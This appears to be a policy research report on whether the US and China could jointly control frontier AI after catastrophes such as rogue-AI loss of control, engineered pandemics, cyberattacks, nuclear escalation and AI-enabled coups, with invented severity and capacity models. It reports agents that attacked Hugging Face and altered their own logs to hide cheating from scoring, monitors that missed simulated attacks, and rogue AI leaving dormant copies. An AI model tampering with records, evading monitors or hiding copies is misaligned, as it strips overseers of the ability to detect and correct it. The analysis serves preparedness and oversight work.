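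In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

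The participants could not settle on a response in the first turn, because the best options depended on who had attacked and were incompatible with each other. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise quickly to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Two governments could perhaps agree on such steps before they agreed on the cause.

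In both turns, participants wanted to switch off the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable. Private companies, some of them abroad, controlled the machines, and an off switch might work only if it was physically built into each one. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents, but none knew how best to do it. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telephone and data networks, so officials might have no safe way to organise anything.

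All four groups thought they would need to cooperate with other countries, including China, and wished someone had set up a back channel beforehand. The two governments have since started to build one. But in every run at least some participants wanted to keep developing AI because they expected to need it for defence. A joint halt would have to allow for this demand or overcome it.

RAND deliberately chose an extreme form of loss of control for the exercise, nobody played the Chinese government, and one of the four groups consisted mostly of junior analysts. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people would find missing than of how likely the scenario is. It may also make attribution look too easy, since participants learned the cause within a week, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents. A deadly attack would attract far more investigators, but they would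 also have much more evidence to work through.

#### What companies can switch off

An AI system is easiest to stop while it runs only on its developer's computers. Even then, as of September 2026, large systems had no single off switch because they ran across many machines, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Companies relied on several layers of monitoring and shutdown tools.

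OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

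In Anthropic's published tests, its monitoring system missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. The research organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Other tools take away what an agent needs. The software company MuleSoft sells one that blocks an agent's login credentials, either for a single request or across a whole company's account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed a more ambitious tool, a chip that runs only with a valid licence. This could stop a system even after it had left its developer, provided that every country with advanced chips required the same mechanism, so governments would first need much of an international agreement in place.

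#### What governments could do about a system that has spread

Once copies of a rogue AI are running on computers around the world, the remaining options are drastic. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. The US could disable electronics over large areas with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, try to shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. Vermeer doubts that any of the three would work reliably, even if the AI were so dangerous that governments would accept enormous damage to stop it.

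Some ways of stopping an AI that is still running could also make it harder for governments to cooperate. Nuclear electromagnetic pulses could wreck the power and telephone systems that people would need to organise a response, while the AI might survive on protected equipment or restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the pulses for the start of a war. An internet shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and armed forces. Even if it succeeded, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet. AI tools built to counter the AI would do less damage, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control.

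A government that used the first two measures would reduce its own remaining capacity and every other government's. The severity that matters for the workable range therefore includes the harm done by the response. Even if a catastrophe left both governments above the minimum capacity, the attempt to end it could push them below that minimum.

Vermeer did not assess local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. These would do much less harm, but in many countries only the local authorities could carry them out. He concludes that governments need to plan the coordination before a crisis, because they would not have time to start from nothing during one.

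Planning for a loss of control over AI is at an early stage. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently once it is in use. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

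They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and its signs. They recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and that developers prepare containment measures they can use quickly. Rehearsals would also help. The long delay in Australia shows why the reporting rule would need a deadline and a contact available at night.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents, in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI works against human control. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly. Companies and regulators could install these now without much political difficulty. For an AI that resists control, he proposes deliberate steps of increasing force, from closer monitoring, through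 shutting down networks and data centres, to cutting off electricity and factories in the worst case.

He also separates containing a system from neutralising it. Containment takes away the infrastructure the system depends on. Neutralisation has to follow before anyone restores that infrastructure, because otherwise the system can resume. Neutralisation may be straightforward after an accident, but an AI that resists could leave dormant copies on scattered devices or persuade people to help it. Governments might then have to keep networks or power stations switched off while they searched for copies, even though they would need both to build a joint body.

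Better preparation for shutdowns would ease this problem. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that food, medicines and essential power will last. But he leaves out detection, verification and international politics, which would take up much of a joint body's time.

### Systems that society depends on

A government may leave a dangerous system running because switching it off would do more harm, or because only those responsible know how to fix it. The US government had to rely on those responsible after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Oil flowed from BP's well until 15 July. The government supervised the work and brought in its own scientists, but it had no equipment for sealing a well about a mile under water. BP and its contractors had the ships, the tools and most of the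 engineers. When reporters asked why the government did not push BP aside, Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, suggested that it had nothing to replace the company with.

BP also had the best information about the leak and a financial reason to understate it, because the fines depended on how much oil escaped. For about a month the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later put the early flow at around 62,000. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over its estimates.

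After a catastrophe, the developer responsible might be the only organisation that understood the AI system well enough to find every copy. Governments would then have to keep the company in business, with its staff at work and its computers running, while they investigated it. A rival government might think they were protecting the company.

Chernobyl shows how hard it can be to give up a technology after it has caused a disaster. The explosion in April 1986 destroyed one of four reactors, and the Soviet authorities restarted the other three by the end of 1987. Ukraine's parliament later voted to close the whole plant by 1993, but reversed the decision because the country was short of energy. The last reactor, which had the same basic design as the one that exploded, shut down in December 2000, after the G7 and the European Union had promised to help pay for alternatives.

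The comparison is imperfect, because engineers had modified the surviving reactors and could shut them down at any time. But it suggests that a joint body that bans a model might also have to offer a replacement to countries whose hospitals or tax offices rely on that model.

Governments have started to use commercial models, although there is little evidence that they depend on them yet. In Australia, where the breach happened, a September 2025 briefing from the Department of Finance described a plan to use much more AI across the public service, including for policy advice. The public service was already testing a chat system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, hosted inside the country (iTnews, *Gov quietly launches onshore instance of GPT-4o for APS*). A month later, OpenAI won a second government contract without competition, and new guidance recommended that agencies let staff use public tools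 such as ChatGPT for routine official information (Startup Daily, *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract*, 2025).

The first contract, with the Treasury, was worth only A$50,000 for one year. An office that uses a chat system to draft documents can go back to writing them without it. Dependence begins when the staff who knew how to do the work have left, or when the work has grown beyond what people can manage. Gruetzemacher counts such dependence as a form of accidental loss of control, because a society might lose the necessary skills or be unable to agree to switch the systems off.

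The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is a weak test of how much customers depend on frontier models. They went without both models for more than two weeks, but they could switch to competitors. If an order covered every frontier model, they would have no other to switch to. Governments could avoid most of this disruption by halting only training, but this would be enough only if no existing model had caused the catastrophe.

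### Building a joint body while the threat continues

Two governments need little equipment to negotiate, but they need to know that their messages are genuine and private. A rogue AI inside the telephone network could read their proposals, delay them or imitate an official's voice. Diplomats might still be able to meet in person and confirm messages with codes they had exchanged on paper. A courier can fly from Washington to Beijing in about 14 hours, which is fast enough to agree on a halt but very slow for a treaty that takes dozens of exchanges.

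Negotiators could reduce the number of exchanges by meeting in one place with broad authority to commit their states. Leaders would have to trust them with decisions they would normally make themselves. Meeting in one place would also let the talks continue if governments shut down networks to contain the AI. Each side would only need to know about the shutdown in advance, so that it didn't mistake the silence for an attack.

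Evidence is a harder problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own actions to keep the test's automatic scoring system from detecting their cheating. They showed no sign of trying to mislead two governments, but the altered records could still mislead an investigator. If a system can edit its own logs, investigators need to check them against other records, such as the victim's.

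Even the size of the attack was unclear at first. Early accounts described one or two agents, but six weeks later METR counted about 700 that had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Part of the difference arose because OpenAI was running two models as many separate agents. METR, working with Redwood Research, could reach its figure because OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI also decided which dates the two groups would examine. A Chinese investigator might not accept conclusions based on evidence chosen by an American company.

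A rogue AI that is still running also makes cheating harder to recognise. If inspectors find a Chinese data centre running undeclared work, the owner may be breaking the agreement, or the AI may have taken over some of the chips. Sanctions would make sense in the first case and urgent help in the second. A joint body would need a rule for this from the start, perhaps one that lets a country report an infected site without penalty. Cheats would then claim that their sites were infected, so inspectors would have to isolate the site whatever the owner said. If they ordered a complete shutdown, a separate meter on the power line could confirm it even if every log inside was false.

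Advice from AI would also be suspect. Analysts would have too much data to read without AI, and officials used to asking a model for policy advice would probably keep doing so. If the rogue system was a version of the same model, or had reached the servers that ran it, nobody could be sure of the model's answers. No investigation has found that a commercial model misled a government in this way. During a crisis, though, doubt alone could be damaging, since each side might suspect that the other's proposals came from the rogue system.

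Officials could reduce this risk by using older models on isolated computers and by comparing answers from several developers' models. The two governments could also each analyse the same evidence with their own systems and compare results. Agreement would be fairly convincing unless both governments' systems had been trained on the same flawed material. A government fighting the rogue system would be short of the time and skilled people these precautions require.

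Time matters more in this kind of catastrophe than after an earthquake. Governments' remaining capacity usually starts to recover once a disaster is over, but it may keep falling while an AI is still doing damage. Suppose, for illustration, that after 30 days it falls to the minimum they need to act. If investigators identify the cause in nine days, as OpenAI did in July, the two governments have 21 days to agree and act. If investigators take 54 days, the chance to act will have passed before the governments know the cause. Faster attribution could therefore be worth as much as stronger infrastructure.

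### Whether a continuing threat would sustain political will

The reaction to a disaster usually fades, as the rise in Americans' trust in their government did after 11 September 2001, and leaders soon have other problems to deal with. An AI that was still attacking would keep reminding governments why they had started to negotiate, and would give them a common enemy. In the RAND exercise, all four groups wanted to work with China once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible.

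The Second World War offers some support for this argument. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, but they drafted plans for the United Nations in 1944 while they were fighting Germany. Fifty countries signed its charter in June 1945, before the war with Japan had ended. But when the United States and Britain agreed in 1943 to pool their work on the atomic bomb, they kept it secret from the Soviet Union. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy only in 1946, after the common enemy had gone, and the proposal failed. The shared threat was enough to create a new organisation but not to make rivals share their most dangerous technology, and pooling would require something closer to that kind of sharing.

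COVID-19 is a less encouraging example. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement but did not adopt it until May 2025, two years after the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. The disease continued to kill people for years, but that did not make governments hurry, and many voters had grown tired of restrictions well before the talks ended.

A continuing threat can also strengthen the case against a joint halt. While the attack lasts, each government has a reason to build better AI for its own defence, as some of RAND's participants wanted. A government might even hope to capture the rogue system and use it. Even if leaders sincerely want to cooperate, the emergency could take up all their time and most of their technical staff. In that case, the threat increases support for a joint body while governments' capacity to build one continues to fall.

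If the AI attacks openly, people know that the danger is real, and governments know that they haven't removed it. If it stops attacking but leaves dormant copies behind, as Gruetzemacher fears, the public may conclude that the crisis is over. Governments would then have to justify intrusive inspections and expensive restrictions when nobody could show that the threat remained.

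## How severity and remaining capacity trade off in different catastrophes

An AI that kept attacking would make governments more willing to share control but less able to. Other catastrophes would affect willingness and capacity in different proportions, and a model with invented numbers helps show why those proportions matter.

### An invented model

Severity, *S*, runs from 0 (no harm) to 10 (the worst any government could survive). Remaining capacity is 1 − *kS*, where 1 is full capacity and *k* is the share of full capacity a government loses with each one-point rise in severity. A joint body needs a capacity of at least 0.5, and governments become willing to create one when *S* reaches 5.

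Governments' capacity falls to the minimum needed to act when severity, *S*, reaches 0.5/*k*. If *k* is 0.08, this happens at a severity of 6.25. Governments start to want a joint body at 5, so they are both willing and able to act between 5 and 6.25. If *k* is 0.15, capacity is too low above 3.3, so governments can no longer act by the time they want a joint body. If *k* is 0.05, they can still act at a severity of 10.

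Preparation lowers the minimum, for example by giving negotiators a finished draft to start from. The table shows the effect of reducing the minimum from 0.5 to 0.3.

| Capacity lost per step (*k*) | Workable range, minimum 0.5 | Workable range, minimum 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| 0.08 | 5 to 6.25 | 5 to 8.75 |
| 0.15 | None (capacity fails above 3.3) | None (capacity fails above 4.7) |

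Preparation helps least against the catastrophes that damage capacity most. Lowering the minimum by 0.1 raises the upper limit by 0.1/*k*, which is 1.25 steps when *k* is 0.08 but only 0.67 when *k* is 0.15. In the worst case, governments would have to lower the minimum to 0.25 to have any range. They could also protect their institutions better, which reduces *k*, or become willing to act at a lower severity. If they became willing at 4.5 and had a minimum of 0.3, the worst-case range would be only 4.5 to 4.7.

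Many catastrophes could fall outside a narrow range. If *k* is 0.08 and every severity from 5 to 10 is equally likely, one catastrophe in four would fall within the range without preparation, and three in four would after preparation. Smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, so the true shares might be higher.

### How researchers classify catastrophes

Most of the difference between catastrophes in this model comes from *k*, so it matters which kinds are compared. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. It describes them along seven dimensions, including whether the harm was intended, whether a person or an AI caused it, and whether it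 came from one AI system or several interacting.

These dimensions are meant to help people choose safeguards, so they mostly concern how harm comes about and are less useful for estimating how much capacity a government would have left. Chin also classes weapons such as engineered viruses as mainly affecting those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin and colleagues (2018), is closer to what a planner would need. It sorts catastrophes by which critical systems they affect, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A planner judging whether a joint body is still possible would also need to know what the event spares, whether its cause is still active, whether it hits the United States and China alike, and whether people would recognise AI as the cause.

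### An AI-assisted engineered pandemic

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the scenario, extremists posing as a biotechnology start-up use AI tools to engineer a virus, which they release in several cities at once.

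| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 |

Sixty million deaths would be about 0.7% of the world's population. If officials died at the same rate, a ministry with 1,000 staff would lose about seven. The Haitian earthquake killed between about a sixth and a third of the country's civil servants, and a pandemic that killed the same share of people worldwide would kill 1.4 to 2.7 billion. Illness and fear would keep many more officials at home, but the virus would not damage power lines, data centres or records, so *k* is probably low for a pandemic.

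Governments' willingness to act is more doubtful. In the scenario, the authorities identify the culprits and their AI tools by 12 August, when fewer than 10,000 people have died. Over the following year, the death toll grows about 6,200-fold. Governments would therefore know the cause long before they knew the severity, and could spend the months in between treating the attack as a police matter.

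By the last stage of the scenario, governments have formed an international commission of inquiry while people are still dying. This assumes that they can still create at least a small joint institution. The 14 participants, who included experts from the United States, China, Germany and Australia, played the commission's members. None wanted to wait and see, but they had little interest in creating entirely new regimes and preferred to strengthen existing ones. Their favourite measure was managed access, which means checking who may use the most powerful biological design tools.

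The organisers asked the participants about biological tools, so the answers are weak evidence of what participants would want for frontier AI in general. They do suggest that the blame might fall on specialised programs like the ones the extremists used, which predict how proteins fold and how viruses interact with human cells. After such an attack, a government could reasonably ask why it should give up control of general-purpose systems that had played no part in it.

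Real investigators might also struggle to find out that AI was involved. In the scenario, investigators find evidence of this at the group's rural compound. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reports a widespread expectation that attackers would use biological agents covertly, which makes quick detection and attribution central to deterring them.

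People might disagree about what to do even when the evidence is undisputed. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises at RAND with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus while several states and armed groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only added to them, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them.

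In that scenario the cause is still active, because others are trying to make the same kind of weapon. The extremists in the Munich exercise had also drafted a plan to revive and modify the 1918 influenza virus. A pandemic would reach both the United States and China, but the deaths in each would depend on its hospitals and how soon it had a vaccine.

### A cyberattack on power and payments

An attack on payments could cost far less than a pandemic and still do more to stop a government from working. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and estimated a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years (Lloyd's, 2023). In the scenario, the attackers hit several financial organisations at once, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*.

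Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* explains that the $3.5 trillion estimate for a systemic cyber-attack is an average of three versions of the attack. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*. Lloyd's *Human pandemic scenario*, from the same series, puts the cost of a pandemic at $13.6 trillion, almost four times the cyber-attack average.

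In the payments scenario, the United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. The American loss equals about 4% of the country's 2023 output and the Chinese loss about 2.6%, so the gap between the two is smaller relative to output than in dollars.

A loss of $3.5 trillion over five years is less than 1% of world output in that period. Most of the damage to a government would come in the first weeks, when it could not pay its staff or suppliers. Annual economic figures don't show this, because output lost in March and recovered in June barely changes the total.

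In 2015, Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack on the US power grid. Malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people, some of them for weeks. The cost to the US economy ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Washington and New York lose power, but China and most of the United States do not. Neither this scenario nor the payments scenario has both systems fail, although the outages in Spain and Puerto Rico showed how quickly a power failure can stop payments.

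In the invented model, a combined attack would probably have a high *k*, because it would disable systems that nearly every official uses while sparing most people and buildings. It might also kill too few people to make governments want a joint body. An attack large enough to make them want one could therefore come close to the case with *k* at 0.15, where no level of severity leaves governments both willing and able to act. A smaller attack would resemble those on Costa Rica, after which the government still worked but had no reason to share control of AI.

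People might not blame AI, because an intrusion planned by an AI can look like one planned by a foreign intelligence service, and the attackers would have good reason to leave that impression. The attackers might also still be inside the networks, ready to strike again when engineers restore power.

### Loss of control with AI spread across networks

Vermeer considers a rogue AI that spreads worldwide. It could do similar damage to networks, and it would keep acting. People, buildings and paper records might survive at first, but officials could not trust their computers or messages. Both powers would probably be hit, because each has large networks and many chips.

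In the Robot Insurgency exercise by Smith and colleagues, participants had to recognize what was happening before they could decide on a response. Governments might recognize an AI catastrophe more easily than an ordinary cyberattack, because the system would keep leaving evidence. But the Mengesha pilot suggests that governments could need nearly every function at once, so a single gap could make the response fail even if overall capacity was well above the assumed minimum.

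Humanity can also lose control without any attack. Chin distinguishes gradual loss of control from sudden loss, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes decisive catastrophes from ones that accumulate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humanity could gradually and permanently lose power without an initial incident or a cascade through infrastructure.

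The invented model shows why gradual loss could be worse for a joint body. Suppose severity rises by one step a year and *k* is 0.08. If people slowly get used to the harm, the severity at which they demand action also rises, say by half a step a year from its starting value of 5. Severity doesn't reach that level until year ten. Capacity drops below the minimum early in year seven and has fallen to 0.2 by year ten. A sudden catastrophe of severity 6 would have left governments both willing and able to act.

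### AI-triggered military escalation

Military escalation has the widest range of possible damage, from a crisis in which nobody dies to a nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games.

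All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a simulated accident worsened an already extreme choice. The models never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a time limit, where its median peak on a 1,000-point escalation scale was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games.

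The simulation is poor evidence of how likely such a war is, because the models were playing a game and controlled no real weapons. But human leaders who take advice from an AI could still pick up its tendency to avoid concessions.

The accidents in Payne's study also illustrate a problem with attribution. The player whose action went wrong knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. After a real strike, one government might know that an AI system had misread a radar signal but be unable to convince the other of this without revealing its most secret military records.

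The damage from a nuclear war depends mainly on when the escalation stops. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. A single explosion at sea could terrify people worldwide without destroying any ministry, while one in a capital could kill much of a government. An exchange of hundreds of warheads between the United States and China would probably destroy both countries' command centres, power and communications, and any trust between them.

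Scientists disagree about how a nuclear war would affect countries far from the fighting. One team estimates that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate enough to cause famine, killing more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. *Extinction of the human species* reports these figures but notes that another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. If the first team is right, even a South Asian war with 250 warheads could cut food production by 30% or more in both the United States and China. Both governments would start with nearly full capacity, then lose it over the following years to hunger and unrest.

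A crisis that stops just short of nuclear use might be the most favourable case for cooperation. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 did almost no physical damage to either superpower. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fear alone had made them willing to cooperate. The model cannot represent this, because it makes willingness to cooperate depend on harm already done. Both sides still kept their own arsenals, so their cooperation fell well short of pooling.

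### Seizure of a state by people using AI

A group that uses AI to seize a state may leave the state's capacity undamaged. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could also build secret loyalties into systems that other people later use. According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, the most likely perpetrators are heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officers, and such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

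*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to a coup. Conspirators could turn the existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within three days. After Myanmar's army took power in February 2021, large numbers of doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike, and many hospitals and banks closed, which limited what the new rulers could do. If AI systems were doing the work, the rulers could keep the hospitals and banks open without the strikers.

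A successful seizure of power could therefore score close to zero on all three measures of severity, since it might kill nobody, do little economic damage and leave every government function working. In the model, remaining capacity would be close to 1, well above any minimum. But the people who seized power would control that capacity, including the data centres, inspectors and diplomats, and would have little reason to let a joint body take away the technology that put them in power.

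The new rulers might even agree to a joint body, if it recognised them as the lawful government and stopped their opponents from developing AI of their own. Other governments would then be helping to keep them in power, but if those governments refused to deal with them, no one else could open the country's data centres. After the coup in Myanmar, the United Nations continued for years to seat the ousted government's ambassador, but he could not have let an inspector into a building in Yangon.

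Remaining capacity should count only if the people who hold it are willing to use it for a joint body. By that definition, a seizure of power in Washington or Beijing could leave too little capacity for such a body within a day, even though the other power would be unharmed and probably alarmed. Whether anyone saw AI as the cause would depend on how power was seized. Armed robots in the streets would leave little doubt, but an elected leader who used AI to monitor opponents and replace civil servants could present each step as ordinary politics.

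### Simultaneous failure of financial systems or AI providers

Many organisations can fail at once without an attack if they all rely on the same supplier or react to the same signal. The nearest real case for AI providers involved ordinary software: on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. China was largely unaffected because organisations there seldom use CrowdStrike.

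A failure of the big American AI companies would probably harm countries just as unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, where companies and government offices use Chinese models. After such a failure, the US government might want limits on AI, but China would have suffered little, and its government might see a chance to catch up.

Financial trouble spreads across borders more easily. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9% within minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. If AI trading systems caused a much larger crash, people might blame banks, speculators or the central bank long before they blamed AI.

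In both versions, people and armed forces survive and electricity remains available. Governments could meet and negotiate, as finance ministers did in 2008, and the immediate cause would usually stop once engineers withdrew an update or an exchange suspended trading. Governments would usually have the capacity to act unless hospitals, payrolls and tax offices had come to depend on the failed AI services. The more likely problem is that governments would respond with new rules for banks or backup requirements for AI companies, which each could adopt alone.

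### The six profiles compared

The last column of the table is a judgement based on these scenarios and precedents, since nobody has measured any of the ranges.

| Profile | Damaged | Spared | Cause still active? | US and China hit alike? | Recognised as caused by AI? | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Health, staffing | Power, networks, records | The virus is, and others may copy it | Broadly | Only if investigators find the tools | Wide, if governments blame AI |
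| Cyberattack on power and payments | Electricity, banking, payroll | Most people and buildings | Often | Depends on the target | Doubtful | Narrow or empty |
| Loss of control across networks | Computers, trust in messages | People and buildings, at first | Yes | Probably | Probably, after some delay | Shrinks while the AI is active |
| Military escalation | Anything from nothing to capitals and harvests | Depends on when it stops | Until a ceasefire holds | Yes, if they fight each other | Hard to prove | Open after a near miss, empty after a large war |
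| Seizure of a state | Lawful control | Ministries, armed forces, compute | Yes, in government | Usually only one | Depends on the route | Empty if the new rulers refuse |
| Failure of finance or AI providers | Credit, payments, AI services | People, power, armed forces | Usually not for long | Finance more than AI services | Quickly for AI services, slowly for markets | Enough capacity, little will |

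The pandemic and the near miss look most favourable to government action, because both can frighten governments without disabling them. However, the pandemic may draw their attention to biological tools, and the near miss may draw it to nuclear command, rather than to frontier AI. The loss of control gives governments the strongest reason to establish joint control of frontier AI, but it also erodes their capacity to do so.

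### Where the model goes wrong

Measuring severity as a single number hides much of the difference between these profiles. Chin cites an earlier taxonomy that describes harm in 11 ways, including how far it reaches, whether it is reversible and whether it recurs. A government can plan around a reversible loss, but harm that recurs may undo the government's repairs.

A better model would use at least two numbers. Let *D* be the harm that frightens people and *F* the loss of government functions, both from 0 to 10. Governments are willing to act when *D* is at least 5. Their capacity is 1 − 0.1*F*, and they are able to act when it is at least 0.5, which means *F* is at most 5. A pandemic with *D* at 8 and *F* at 2 meets both conditions. A cyberattack that erased a state's records, with *D* at 1 and *F* at 7, meets neither.

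The original model is a special case of this one, in which *F* is always a fixed multiple of *D*. A *k* of 0.08 means that each step of frightening harm brings 0.8 of a step in lost functions. Real catastrophes have no fixed ratio, even within one profile. A nuclear explosion over a capital and one over a desert might cause similar fear worldwide but would do very different damage to the government. Two numbers still can't represent a coup, because they don't show who holds the capacity.

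Nobody knows the thresholds either. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives four examples of AI catastrophe (disrupted infrastructure, compromised energy systems, engineered pathogens and military escalation) and says the losses from each may follow a different distribution, with unknown averages and extremes. Analysts therefore can't estimate how often a catastrophe would fall within a given range of losses, even if they knew the thresholds.

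Small errors matter a lot when the range is narrow. With *k* at 0.08 and a minimum of 0.5, the range runs from 5 to 6.25. Raising the minimum to 0.6 shrinks it to a single point at 5. If the minimum stays at 0.5 but each end of the range could be wrong by up to 2 steps in either direction, independently and with every value equally likely, the range would be empty about 24% of the time.

The model also starts governments at full capacity. The RAND exercises in Europe, where officials struggled with an AI crisis although their offices were intact, suggest that this is too high. If governments start at 0.7, capacity falls to the minimum of 0.5 at a severity of 2.5 when *k* is 0.08, and at 4 when *k* is 0.05. The range of qualifying severities is then empty in all three original cases, including the one where capacity had seemed sufficient up to a severity of 10.

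Capacity probably doesn't fall in a straight line either, because it can collapse suddenly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* draws on research into complex systems, in which one failure overloads neighbouring parts, the overload spreads, and the whole system changes state at a critical threshold. Suppose capacity falls gently, with *k* at 0.05, until severity reaches 6, and then drops from 0.7 to 0.2. The workable range ends at 6 instead of 10. Reducing the minimum to 0.3 would not extend that range, and governments just short of the drop would think they had plenty of capacity left.

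Such a collapse is possible but not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a failure in one sector will not necessarily spread to connected sectors, since backup equipment, alternative suppliers and emergency institutions can contain it. A disruption becomes much more dangerous when it also weakens these safeguards, for example if a blackout disables the telephones engineers need to restore power.

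Damage can also level off as a catastrophe gets worse. The National Academies committee notes that the loss of sunlight after a nuclear war may stop growing in proportion to the amount of smoke once the smoke is thick enough. A government that has already moved its essential work to paper and generators loses little more if the rest of the grid fails. A worse catastrophe could then increase its will to act without reducing its capacity much further.

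## Whether recovery and uneven damage leave room to act

Governments would have months or years to act after a catastrophe, but the severity model compares their political will and capacity at a single moment. Capacity usually recovers over time and political will usually fades, so a government that can build nothing in the first week may be able to build a joint body later, if it still wants one. Damage also varies from place to place, and a government that still has its ministries can do work that others can't.

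### Recovery against fading will

Suppose political will and capacity both run from 0 to 1. Will starts at 0.9 just after the catastrophe and halves every 12 months, and governments give up on a joint body once will falls below 0.5. After *t* months, will is 0.9 × 2^(−*t*/12), which reaches 0.5 after 10.2 months.

The catastrophe leaves capacity 0.7 below its full level of 1. Repairs halve this shortfall every 8 months, so capacity after *t* months is 1 − 0.7 × 2^(−*t*/8). A joint body needs a capacity of 0.6, which governments regain after 6.5 months. They are then both willing and able to act for 3.7 months. If the shortfall halves only every 18 months, they regain enough capacity at 14.5 months, more than four months after they stop being willing to act. If it halves about every 12.6 months, they regain enough capacity just as their willingness ends.

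| Change to the example | Capacity suffices from month | Will lasts until month | Months left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Shortfall halves every 18 months | 14.5 | 10.2 | None |
| Shortfall halves every 18 months, but 0.5 is enough | 8.7 | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| Will halves every 8 months | 6.5 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Worse catastrophe: will starts at 1, capacity at 0.1 | 9.4 | 12 | 2.6 |

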